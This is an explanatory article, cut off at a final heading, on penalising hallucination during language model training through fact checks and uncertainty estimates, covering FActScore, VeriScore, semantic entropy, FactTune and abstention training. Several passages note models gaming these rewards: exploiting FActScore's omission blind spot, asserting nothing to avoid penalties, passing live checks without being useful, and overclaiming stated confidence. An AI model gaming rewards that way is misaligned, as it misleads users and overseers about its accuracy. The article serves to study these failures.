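# Penalising hallucination with factuality checks and uncertainty estimates

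## Fact checks, entropy and ensembles: the parts of a hallucination penalty

In research on language models, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the model's sources do not support, such as an invented court case, a wrong drug dose, or a detail in a summary that the article never contained. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of detection methods, uses nearly the same definition. The word covers errors with different causes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "confabulations" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a new random seed may change them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right variant of the KRAS protein on one run and a wrong variant on the next. The paper distinguishes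 confabulations from answers that are wrong in the same way every time, for instance because the training data repeat a common misconception.

After a language model's initial training, developers usually adjust it by rewarding some answers over others, and they can penalise hallucinations during this phase. The penalty can depend on a factuality check, which compares an answer with outside documents, on an estimate of how unsure the model is, or on both. The two methods miss different errors, and training algorithms use them differently.

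### Rewards and the algorithms that use them

The model under training is the policy, written π(y|x): the probability of answer y to question x. A reward r(x,y) is a number attached to that answer. A simple rule can supply it, such as a comparison with a dataset's gold answer, or a reward model can. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how developers build a reward model: people choose between pairs of answers, and a second network learns scores whose differences predict the choices. Training then seeks the policy that maximises

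E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the same model before this phase began. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards texts where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or settle on one high-scoring answer.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of three algorithms that recur in work on factuality. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it for robots and games. PPO samples outputs and computes an advantage for each, which is how much better the output did than a separate value model predicted. It then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage, but "clips" the gain once the new probability differs from the old by more than a set proportion (20% worked best in their tests),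 to limit how much a single update changes the model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model, which for language models is often about as large as the policy. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy answers the same question many times, 64 in that project, and the group provides its own baseline:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

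Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward while training runs. It takes pairs of answers to one question, a preferred y_w and a rejected y_l, and minimises

−log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the policy favours y_w over y_l by more than the reference model does. A developer who wants factual answers can run the fact check once, in advance, and let its scores decide which answer of each pair is the preferred one.

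### One formula for the penalty

Most ways of penalising hallucination through reward fit a single form:

R = R_task − a·F − b·U

R_task rewards the other qualities the answer should have, such as being correct, helpful or properly formatted. F measures failed fact checks, either as a count or as a share of the answer's claims. U estimates uncertainty. The weights a and b are the amounts of task reward the developer would give up to lower F and U, respectively, by one unit.

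*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical model, presents the version with b = 0 as the standard one. The reward is then the task reward minus a weight times the fraction of claims that are hallucinated. In the report's own variant, the weight depends on the answer's task reward, so the penalty is close to zero below 0.75 and reaches full strength above 0.95. This is meant to avoid discouraging the model from attempting hard medical reasoning early in training.

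Some designs reward supported claims instead of penalising unsupported ones. *KnowRL* (2025) splits a model's reasoning into atomic facts, checks each against a knowledge base, and adds the supported share to the rewards for correctness and format. Since the supported share is one minus the unsupported share, the change matters only when a text contains nothing to check. KnowRL gives such a text 0, the same as a text in which every fact fails. Baichuan-M3's penalty also gives it 0, but that is the best possible score under a penalty, so asserting nothing is more attractive there than under KnowRL's reward.

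### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer is seldom true or false as a whole. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported with unsupported information. Their method, which most later checks follow, first breaks the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. It then retrieves passages on each claim from a chosen source, Wikipedia in their case. Finally a person or a language model labels the claim as supported or not. The score is the supported share:

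f(y) = (number of supported claims in y) / (number of claims in y)

Under human labelling, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI scored 71.5%. The labelling cost about $4 per biography, and an automatic version estimated a model's score to within two percentage points.

Whether a claim is "supported" depends on the source. Min and colleagues assume that the source does not contradict itself, that whether it supports a claim is beyond dispute, and that every claim matters equally. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there. Even so, when they examined 30 PerplexityAI claims labelled unsupported, three were labelling errors and one came from an inconsistency in Wikipedia. The score also excludes questions the model declined to answer and ignores how much an answer omits, which models exploit when the score is used as a reward.

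Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the procedure to answers that mix facts with advice, opinion or fiction. Their tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, uses each as a Google query, and has a language model judge it against up to ten search results. It also splits text into larger claims. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" stays one claim, which counts as supported only if the results support the founder, year and place. If only the year were wrong, a checker that split the sentence into three atomic claims would give two thirds of the credit, while VeriScore would give none. To reward coverage, VeriScore takes the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), of the supported share P and a recall term R = min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K the median number of claims that models produce in that domain. An answer with seven supported claims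 out of ten has P = 0.7; if K is 14, its recall is 0.5 and its score about 0.58. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 extracting and judging the claims.

The term F penalises claims that a search could not confirm, including obscure truths, far more often than claims shown to be false. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against the search results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The rest were inconclusive, often because a claim was too vague to verify (such as one about an unnamed review article in a named journal) or because no result connected its parts. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", and only about one in sixteen of these had evidence against it. Baichuan-M3 likewise penalises claims that its verifier marks uncertain as well as those it marks refuted.

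Fact checking is also slow. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that the original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, before they rebuilt it for use during training. Uncertainty estimates are appealing largely because they don't need a search engine.

### Three measures of uncertainty

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time, and at each step t it assigns a probability to every token v in its vocabulary. The entropy of that distribution,

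H_t = −Σ_v p(v | x, y_<t) · ln p(v | x, y_<t)

is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely (y_<t stands for the tokens already written). The same formula applied to complete outputs gives the predictive entropy of a question:

PE(x) = −Σ_y p(y|x) · ln p(y|x)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Researchers estimate it from samples because there are too many possible outputs to list. They often divide each output's log-probability by the output's length, since longer texts are less probable for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

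Both quantities count differences in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate the trouble with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats, exactly as if the second answer had been "Rome". Once the two ways of saying Paris merge, it falls to 0.33. Semantic entropy is the entropy after such merging:

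SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c|x) · ln p(c|x)

Here c runs over clusters of answers with the same meaning, and p(c|x) is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in a cluster. Two answers share a cluster if a language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. When token probabilities are unavailable, the discrete version sets p(c|x) to the fraction of samples that fell in the cluster. Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of model and task. The chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one was 0.79 with semantic entropy and 0.69 with ordinary entropy, where guessing would give 0.5. The advantage may not extend to very small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that in models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

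Ensemble variance measures disagreement between separately trained models. In training by reward the ensemble usually consists of K reward models, each scoring the same answer:

Var(x,y) = (1/K) · Σ_k (r_k(x,y) − r̄(x,y))²

with r̄ the average score. Suppose four reward models give one answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and give another 0.6 each. The first answer has the higher mean, 0.7 against 0.6, but its variance is 0.085. With b = 2 its penalised score drops to 0.53 and the second answer wins. If all four models had learned the same mistaken taste, the variance would be zero and the penalty would do nothing.

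### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a model, asked ten times for a scientist's birthplace, names Lyon six times, Grenoble three times and Dijon once. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6·ln 0.6 + 0.3·ln 0.3 + 0.1·ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

out of a possible 2.30 if all ten answers had differed. Had the model named Lyon all ten times, the entropy would be zero, and it would be zero whether or not the scientist was born in Lyon. A false answer that a model gives consistently and with high probability is a confident error, and measures of disagreement among samples cannot see it.

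Such errors are common enough to matter. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters had repeatedly answered correctly and asked them again in a slightly different setting, for example in the voice of a child with a school project. Some of the new answers were false. Between 10% and 40% of these hallucinations lay above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and the pattern held for both token probability and semantic entropy. Instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as assistants, were worse calibrated than their base versions.

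*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how often semantic entropy was exactly zero when GPT-5.4 and three other models hallucinated. The figure ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous trivia questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. Token probabilities caught some of the hallucinations that semantic entropy missed, but in 21% to 56% of these cases, depending on the dataset, they also showed less uncertainty than the typical correct answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, inconsistent errors become much rarer, while errors repeated across samples stay as frequent or become more so. Semantic entropy therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

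The opposite failure is high entropy without error. If the same model is asked ten times to name a French river, it might answer the Loire six times, the Seine three times and the Rhône once. The entropy is again 0.90 nats, yet every answer is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports this effect in programming, where larger models solved harder problems and often did so with a diverse set of correct programs. It concludes that the entropy of answers is not a robust sign of whether a model knows, and that it becomes less robust as models grow.

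*Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a paper of November 2026, separates the two cases for reasoning problems whose final answers a program can mark right or wrong. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) treats the verdict R (1 for success, 0 for failure) as a function of the output Y, and for any such function the chain rule of entropy gives

H(Y) = H(R) + p₊·H(Y | R = 1) + p₋·H(Y | R = 0)

with p₊ and p₋ the probabilities of success and failure. If Lyon is the right birthplace, 0.673 of the 0.898 nats is doubt about whether the answer will be right, and the other 0.225 is variety among the wrong answers. For the rivers, the first and last terms vanish and all 0.898 nats are variety among right answers. A penalty on total entropy charges both questions the same. To charge them differently one needs R, and R comes from a gold answer or a fact check.

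Statisticians make a related distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the thing predicted. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) decomposes uncertainty so that the semantic entropy of a single model measures the aleatoric part. The epistemic part depends on how much different models, all compatible with the training data, would disagree, which is very hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters. Kuhn and colleagues expected an ensemble of language models to improve their results but said it was often too expensive. The link between low semantic entropy and correct answers is therefore a tendency observed on particular kinds of question, and training can disrupt it.

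### Whose uncertainty?

In the literature, "uncertainty" can refer to the policy, the reward model or a sentence in the answer. Entropy and self-agreement (the share of samples that give the same answer) describe the policy's distribution over answers. Ensemble variance measures how much the reward models disagree about a score. Either kind of uncertainty can be high while the other is low. For example, a policy may put nearly all its probability on an answer whose style is new to every reward model, or split its probability between two answers that every reward model scores alike. The third kind is stated confidence, such as "I am 90% sure", which the policy generates as text and which may not match its underlying probabilities. Li and colleagues compared detectors based on stated confidence, samples and probabilities, and found that the usefulness of stated confidence varied strongly across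 tasks and models.

A small student project combines two of these. Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025), in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters on 100 mathematics problems, deducting for sudden spikes in token entropy during the reasoning and adding

(2·correct − 1)·(2·confidence − 1)

for the stated confidence, where "correct" is 1 or 0. Accuracy went from 34% to 37%, a matter of three problems in a hundred, too few to show much even though the paper calls the gain significant. The mean gap between confidence and correctness shrank from 0.38 to 0.29. The formula itself has a flaw. It is linear in confidence, so a model with a 60% chance of being right earns most by claiming 100%.

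### Why a penalty on the question cancels

Semantic entropy is measured per question, so all ten birthplace answers share the value 0.90. If U is that value, each answer loses the same 0.90·b, which lowers the reward but does not change the trained policy.

Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Subtracting b·U(x) from the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(−b·U(x)/β), so the factor cancels. This is an instance of a general lemma that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the question. DPO has the same property because its loss depends on the difference in reward between two answers to the same question.

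In GRPO, a penalty that is the same for every answer to a prompt cancels out. Suppose the six correct answers get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so the advantages are +0.82 and −1.22. With b = 0.5, the entropy penalty subtracts 0.45 from every reward. The rewards become 0.55 and −0.45 and the mean drops to 0.15, but the advantages don't change. Chen and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and a shared deduction cancels there too. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a GRPO advantage measures only an answer's value relative to other answers to the same prompt. In PPO, the deduction cancels more slowly, as the value model learns to predict it.

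The lemma applies to terms that a method adds or subtracts equally across all outputs. It does not apply to a deduction that exempts "I don't know", which makes the policy more likely to abstain on high-entropy questions. It also does not apply when a method multiplies the reward by a question-level factor, because this changes the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty. However, GRPO removes that factor when it divides by the standard deviation.

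Question-level entropy can also act on the policy if the training algorithm differentiates it directly, as a function of the policy's own probabilities, instead of treating it as a fixed number. Schulman and colleagues include such a term in the PPO objective, with a plus sign, to keep the policy exploring. With a minus sign and b smaller than β, the algebra behind the exact solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/(β−b)) · exp(r(x,y)/(β−b))

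The exponent on π_ref exceeds one, so answers that were already likely become more likely. Suppose a reference model gives three answers with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, there is no other reward, and b is half of β. The new probabilities are about 78%, 20% and 2%, whether or not the 60% answer is true. When b reaches β, the optimum collapses to a single answer, which is a risk for any method that uses entropy as its only reward.

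The remaining option is to assign uncertainty to individual answers. Entropy is the average of −ln p over the samples, and −ln p is 0.51 for each Lyon, 1.20 for each Grenoble and 2.30 for Dijon. If each answer is penalised by its own value, the differences remain after the group comparison and favour the most common answer, whether or not it is true. Zou and colleagues' spike penalty is likewise applied answer by answer. *Unlocking Exploration in RLVR* (2025) reverses the sign for correct answers, giving uncertain ones extra reward, and penalises confident errors more heavily. It needs a verifier to tell correct answers from errors.

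A fact check scores each answer individually, so F does not cancel as long as its value differs between answers. If the model gives the same false birthplace ten times, all ten answers fail and earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that in this situation only the KL term in GRPO still produces a gradient. The check has found the confident error that entropy missed, but the policy can learn from it only if at least one sample says something else, such as the right city or "I don't know".

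## FactTune and abstention training: scores computed before training

A developer who trains a model on its own uncertainty has to choose when to measure it. The developer can sample answers from the model before training, score them and store the scores, which then stay frozen during training. Alternatively, the developer can recompute the scores during training from the current policy's answers.

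The difference matters once the policy starts to change. If a model named Lyon as a scientist's birthplace in six samples out of ten, its frozen self-agreement stays at 0.6. A recomputed score would climb to 1.0 if training taught the model to name Lyon every time, even though the model would have gained no information about the scientist. This is the main hazard for methods that reward low entropy during training. Freezing the score removes that route to a higher reward, but it also preserves any mistake the model made confidently before training, and it doesn't cover claims that the policy starts to make only later.

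### How FactTune ranks answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on two kinds of precomputed score, one based on Wikipedia and the other on a model's own confidence. The method, FactTune, dates from 2023, and its models (Meta's Llama-1 and Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters each) are long out of date. The study is still useful because both versions used the same prompts and models, so it directly tests what outside evidence adds.

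Both scores enter training through preference pairs. Llama-1 writes several answers to each prompt, and a scorer grades them. When two answers to the same prompt get different grades, the higher-graded one becomes the preferred answer. The biography set covers 463 well-known people, 288 for training and 125 for testing. Ten biographies of each training person give up to 45 pairs. The medical set covers 295 conditions, 150 for training and 100 for testing, with questions such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" Each training condition has six questions, and each question has six answers. The training sets therefore contain at most 12,960 pairs of biographies and 13,500 pairs of medical answers, none labelled by a person. After supervised fine-tuning on the answers, DPO runs on this fixed set of pairs.

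For the outside signal, an answer's grade is its FActScore against Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 extracts the answer's atomic claims, and a version of Llama-1 fine-tuned for fact checking judges them.

The other signal needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 again extracts the claims, then turns each into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The wording has to be exact. Asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", a model might split its answers between the cello and basketball, and its low confidence would come from the question. Llama-1 answers each question 20 times, and a string-matching rule groups the answers. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the claim's score is either

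maximum confidence = max_k p_k, or expected confidence = Σ_k p_k²

If a model answers "1955" 70% of the time and "1953" 30% of the time, the claim scores 0.70 when the score is the share of the most common answer, and 0.58 when it is the sum of the squared shares. The grade for the whole response is the average score of its claims.

Neither formula contains the claim itself. "Born in 1953" and "born in 1955" lead to the same question, so they get the same score, apart from sampling noise. The score measures how consistently the model answers that question. Training on it can teach the policy which facts to mention, but not which year to give.

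This is also why the score can be used with DPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, so an entropy shared by all of them would cancel. Ten biographies of one person raise different sub-questions, so their averages over those sub-questions differ. If the prompt asked only for the birthplace, every answer would get the same score and there would be no pairs to train on.

The model's confidence and the Wikipedia check can rank the same two biographies in opposite orders. Suppose a scientist was born in Grenoble, but the untrained model always gives her birthplace as Lyon. One biography states her occupation, her nationality and the false birthplace. The other replaces the birthplace with the correct year of a prize. Let the model's confidence be 0.9 each for the occupation and the nationality, 1.0 for the birthplace and 0.5 for the prize year. The first biography averages 0.93 and the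 second 0.77, so DPO trains the model to prefer the one with the false birthplace. The Wikipedia check scores them two thirds and one, so DPO would instead train the model to prefer the second.

### What the Wikipedia check added

The table compares both signals with supervised fine-tuning alone. It gives the average numbers of correct and wrong claims per answer, and the error rate, which is the share of claims that FActScore did not count as correct. "Confidence" is the maximum-confidence version.

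| Model and training | Biographies: correct / wrong | Error rate | Medical: correct / wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, supervised only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 30.4% | 10.0 / 6.9 | 40.0% |
| Llama-1, Wikipedia check | 14.5 / 3.7 | 18.8% | 12.6 / 4.2 | 25.4% |
| Llama-1, confidence | 9.7 / 2.4 | 18.1% | 11.5 / 5.6 | 33.2% |
| Llama-2, supervised only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 31.3% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 37.3% |
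| Llama-2, Wikipedia check | 19.3 / 2.8 | 12.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 19.1% |
| Llama-2, confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 21.7% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 29.4% |

Both signals helped in all four comparisons. In three of them, the confidence score achieved only 43% to 50% of the improvement that the Wikipedia check did. In the fourth, Llama-1's biographies, the confidence score did slightly better, but by making the biographies shorter. The number of correct claims fell by more than a quarter, while the Wikipedia check raised it. One would expect such a fall from a score that steers the policy away from questions it answers inconsistently, since some of the facts it then drops are true. The expected-confidence version performed about the same overall.

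Llama-2 was trained using confidence scores from Llama-1, which generated all the answers in the training pairs and all the samples used to measure confidence. Scores from Llama-2 itself might have worked better or worse.

The comparison also favours the Wikipedia check because FActScore supplied both the training signal and the test. To check the gains, Tian and colleagues had people assess 25 answers from each of two Llama-1 models, the supervised one and the one trained on FActScore. In these human checks, accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as by FActScore. Accuracy on medical answers rose from 66% to 84%, a gain of 18 points, compared with 27 points by FActScore. So the improvement was real, but the automatic score overstated it in medicine. Nobody checked the confidence-trained answers by hand, so the support for those is indirect. Error counts by GPT-4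 correlated closely with FActScore's across all the trained models.

The gains were smaller when training started from Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences. The Wikipedia check lowered its error rate from 22.6% to 17.9% on biographies and from 38.1% to 33.3% on medical questions. Maximum confidence lowered the rates to 20.5% and 37.3%, but it raised the number of wrong claims per medical answer from 6.7 to 7.2. Since most people use chat models, these gains are arguably more relevant than the larger ones in the table.

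The main result compares Llama-2 trained using the Wikipedia check with the unmodified Llama-2-Chat. In the published abstract, the trained model's error rate is 53% lower for biographies and 50% lower for medical questions. However, the underlying biography error rates, 22.6% for Llama-2-Chat and 12.0% for the trained model, give a reduction of 47%. In the preprint, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had reported reductions of 58% for biographies and 40% for medical questions on smaller test sets.

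Training with outside evidence made the answers less fluent. GPT-4, acting as judge, found the confidence-trained model more fluent than the supervised one in 75% of samples, but the Wikipedia-trained model more fluent in only 33%. Comparing whole answers is also imprecise, because the preferred answer may contain false sentences and the rejected one true sentences, and DPO raises or lowers the probability of every sentence in an answer together. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labelling each sentence, so that the model learns only from the correct content of preferred answers and the incorrect content of rejected ones. An independent reproduction of five factuality methods has since tested how well such gains hold up.

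### Refusals as training targets

FactTune's confidence score changes what a long answer covers. On a short question, a model can avoid an uncertain claim only by declining to answer. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do this. Their method uses a question's semantic entropy to choose between two training texts.

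For each question, Llama-3-8B-Instruct first gives a standard answer at a temperature of 0.1, where it nearly always picks its most likely words. It then gives ten more answers at a temperature of 1.0. A second model groups these by meaning, and the discrete semantic entropy is computed from the groups. If the entropy exceeds a threshold τ, the training target is "I don't know the answer." Otherwise the target is the standard answer, whether or not it is true. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of each target. This training uses no reward and does not compare answers, so it avoids the cancellation that makes a question-level penalty ineffective.

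The birthplace question had an entropy of 0.90 nats. At τ = 0.75 its target would be a refusal. At τ = 1.0 its target would be the standard answer, most likely Lyon, and training would push the policy from naming Lyon six times in ten towards naming it every time. The policy's real entropy would fall while the stored entropy stayed at 0.90, so freezing the score doesn't stop the policy from becoming more consistent, even though greater consistency can no longer improve the score.

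Tjandra and colleagues present the method as needing no gold answers, which is true of the training targets but not of the choice of τ. They trained models at nine thresholds between 0.25 and 2.25 and kept the threshold with the best result on validation questions, and measuring that result requires gold answers.

### The Accuracy-Engagement Distance

Accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer is a poor measure of abstention, because a model can keep it high by answering almost nothing. Tjandra and colleagues therefore introduce the Accuracy-Engagement Distance (AED). For a test of D questions, of which the model answers C correctly and I incorrectly and declines the rest,

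AED = √( (I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²) )

Lower scores are better. A model that gets everything right scores 0, one that gets everything wrong scores 1, and one that always declines to answer scores 0.71.

Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right. Then I = 30 and D − C = 30, so its AED is √(1,800/20,000) = 0.30. After training, it declines 30 questions, 20 it used to get wrong and 10 it used to get right. Now I = 10 and D − C = 40, so the AED is √(1,700/20,000) = 0.29. Accuracy on the answered questions rises from 70% to 86%, but the AED barely changes because the lost correct answers almost offset the avoided errors.

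Under this formula, abstention alone can lower the AED of a model that answers everything by at most 29%. Such a model's AED equals its error rate. If it instead declined exactly the questions it would have got wrong, the I term would be zero and the AED would fall by a factor of √2, from 0.30 to 0.21 in the example.

The experiments used four question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine), Natural Questions (real search queries) and SQuAD (questions about passages, here asked without the passages). Each set supplied 2,000 questions for training and 500 for validation. The model answered either in a few words or in a full sentence. One rival method, R-Tuning, uses labels and assigns a refusal to every question the model got wrong in its single answer. The other, R-Tuning-U, needs no labels and uses classical entropy, which treats each distinct wording as a separate answer. The table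 gives average AEDs, with semantic entropy computed with the stronger of two grouping models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

| Test | Untrained | Semantic entropy | Labels (R-Tuning) | Classical entropy (R-Tuning-U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.399 | 0.521 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.469 | 0.438 |
| Sentences, new dataset | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.438 | 0.541 |
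| Short answers, new dataset | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.485 |

Tjandra and colleagues report reductions in AED of up to 30.1% for sentences and 8.7% for short answers, each relative to the weaker rival method, though their introduction calls them reductions in hallucination rates. The 30.1% compares semantic entropy with classical entropy, and training with classical entropy had made the model much worse. Full sentences vary more in wording, so classical entropy labels many known facts as unknown. On BioASQ it produced an AED of 0.65, not far from the 0.71 of a model that always declines to answer. Compared with the model before training on the same datasets, semantic entropy lowered AED by 4% for sentences and 8% for short answers.

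Training helped more where the model knew less, because a model that is mostly wrong has few correct answers to lose by declining to answer. With short answers on SQuAD, training on semantic entropy improved the score from 0.71 to 0.59 (lower is better). On TriviaQA, it left the score at 0.25.

Surprisingly, a signal without labels beat one with labels. Tjandra and colleagues argue that semantic entropy separates known from unknown questions more clearly than the correctness of a single answer, which can be a lucky guess. But the comparison was uneven, because the entropy methods had nine thresholds to choose from and R-Tuning had none. All the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model with light fine-tuning (LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights), and the trained models did not fully fit even their training sets. The experiment shows that semantic entropy is a usable training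 signal on these questions. It is weaker evidence that gold answers add nothing, and on one kind of question they clearly help.

### How often models are confidently wrong

If the scientist was born in Grenoble but the untrained model names Lyon in every sample, the semantic entropy is zero. The abstention method then trains the model to answer "Lyon", and FactTune's confidence score for the birthplace is the highest possible. R-Tuning would have assigned a refusal, and the Wikipedia check would have marked the claim as unsupported. How much this matters depends on how often the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample.

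*Too Consistent to Detect* counts an error as self-consistent only if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all mean the same thing and are all wrong. The study tested semantic entropy on two question sets, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. When errors varied between samples, the chance that a wrong answer scored higher than a right one was 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors it was 0.36 to 0.54, and guessing would give 0.5. In most of the tests, self-consistent errors tended to score slightly lower than right answers, meaning semantic entropy rated them as less likely to be wrong.

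*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) counted confident errors on questions that models were able to answer. It tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, changing the prompt around known questions much as *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* had done. Even prompts that asked for accuracy caused some errors. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful. Depending on the model, prompt and dataset, the models gave false answers to 3% to 14% of the known questions, and were highly certain of 9% to 43% of those answers. Methods for reducing hallucination that worked well on average did disproportionately badly on these confident errors.

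FactTune's confidence score comes from short questions put to the base model, while the claim being scored appears in the middle of a biography. A model may give the right year in all 20 short answers but write the wrong one in the biography, and the wrong claim would still get the highest possible score.

Newer models have the same problem. Pawar and colleagues found many hallucinations for which semantic entropy was zero. They also found that it separated GPT-5.4's hallucinations from its correct answers with a score of only 0.48 to 0.62 across seven datasets, so a threshold on it would sort many questions almost at random. This may be partly because the study grouped answers by the similarity of their text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Two answers that differ in one digit can have nearly identical embeddings, so some of the zeros may hide real disagreement.

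The share of confident answers that are wrong is more useful than any of these numbers for training on a frozen score, because confident answers become the training targets. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and is confident in 56 of those answers and in 12 of its 30 wrong ones. If it learns to decline the other 32 questions, 12 of the 68 remaining targets, or 18%, are false. Its AED also rises, from 0.30 to 0.32, because it loses 14 correct answers to avoid 18 errors.

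Ding (2026), cited in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), found a much higher share on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. The figure is rough because it comes from students' separate runs on unrecorded versions of the model. Some of the agreement also came from a bias towards certain positions in the list of options, which would not occur with open questions.

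Althoubi's own experiment asks whether reasoning, the step-by-step text that many current models write before answering, makes errors more uniform. The models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so nothing else differed. Each answered every question eight times. For a question with n wrong answers, of which n_a give the particular answer a, the collision index

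C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

is the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same. If Grenoble is the right birthplace and the ten samples include six Lyons and one Dijon, then C = 30/42, or 0.71.

Reasoning raised the index in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, typically by about 0.13. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. The index also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, so the increase is not simply due to reasoning leaving only the harder problems unsolved. Meanwhile, the number of errors fell, and problems that the model got right in fewer than half of its samples became 2.7 times rarer on average. So a reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, but a frozen consistency score is less useful for finding those that remain. The benchmarks were mathematics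 and multiple choice, and the effect on open factual questions could be different.

Althoubi also found that, in the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when reasoning was on. A developer who computed this confidence score in one mode and trained the model in the other could end up rewarding errors.

Confident errors tend to differ between models. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Giving an error detector the internal activations of a second model as well as those of the first improved detection of such errors in all of the paper's tests, for example from 0.73 to 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. A second model can therefore supply some of the outside evidence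 that self-agreement lacks, provided the method compares the second model's judgement with the claim. FactTune's confidence score for Llama-2 came from another model, Llama-1, but it measured only how consistently Llama-1 answered the question, not whether its answer matched the biography's claim.

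## Checking answers against the web during training

Checking whether a model's answers agree with each other cannot detect an error that the model repeats consistently, such as a wrong birthplace. Scores stored before training do not cover claims that the policy starts to make later. A live fact check addresses both problems. At each training step, the policy writes several new answers to a question, a checker compares them with documents, and the verdicts become the rewards for that step. However, this gives the policy thousands of chances to find answers that pass the check without being useful.

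Methods differ in where they get the documents used to check an answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks the claims in a long answer against a text supplied with the task if there is one, and against search results otherwise. Methods also differ in how they combine the verdicts on many claims into a single number, and that choice largely determines which shortcuts the policy learns.

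### From two minutes to five seconds

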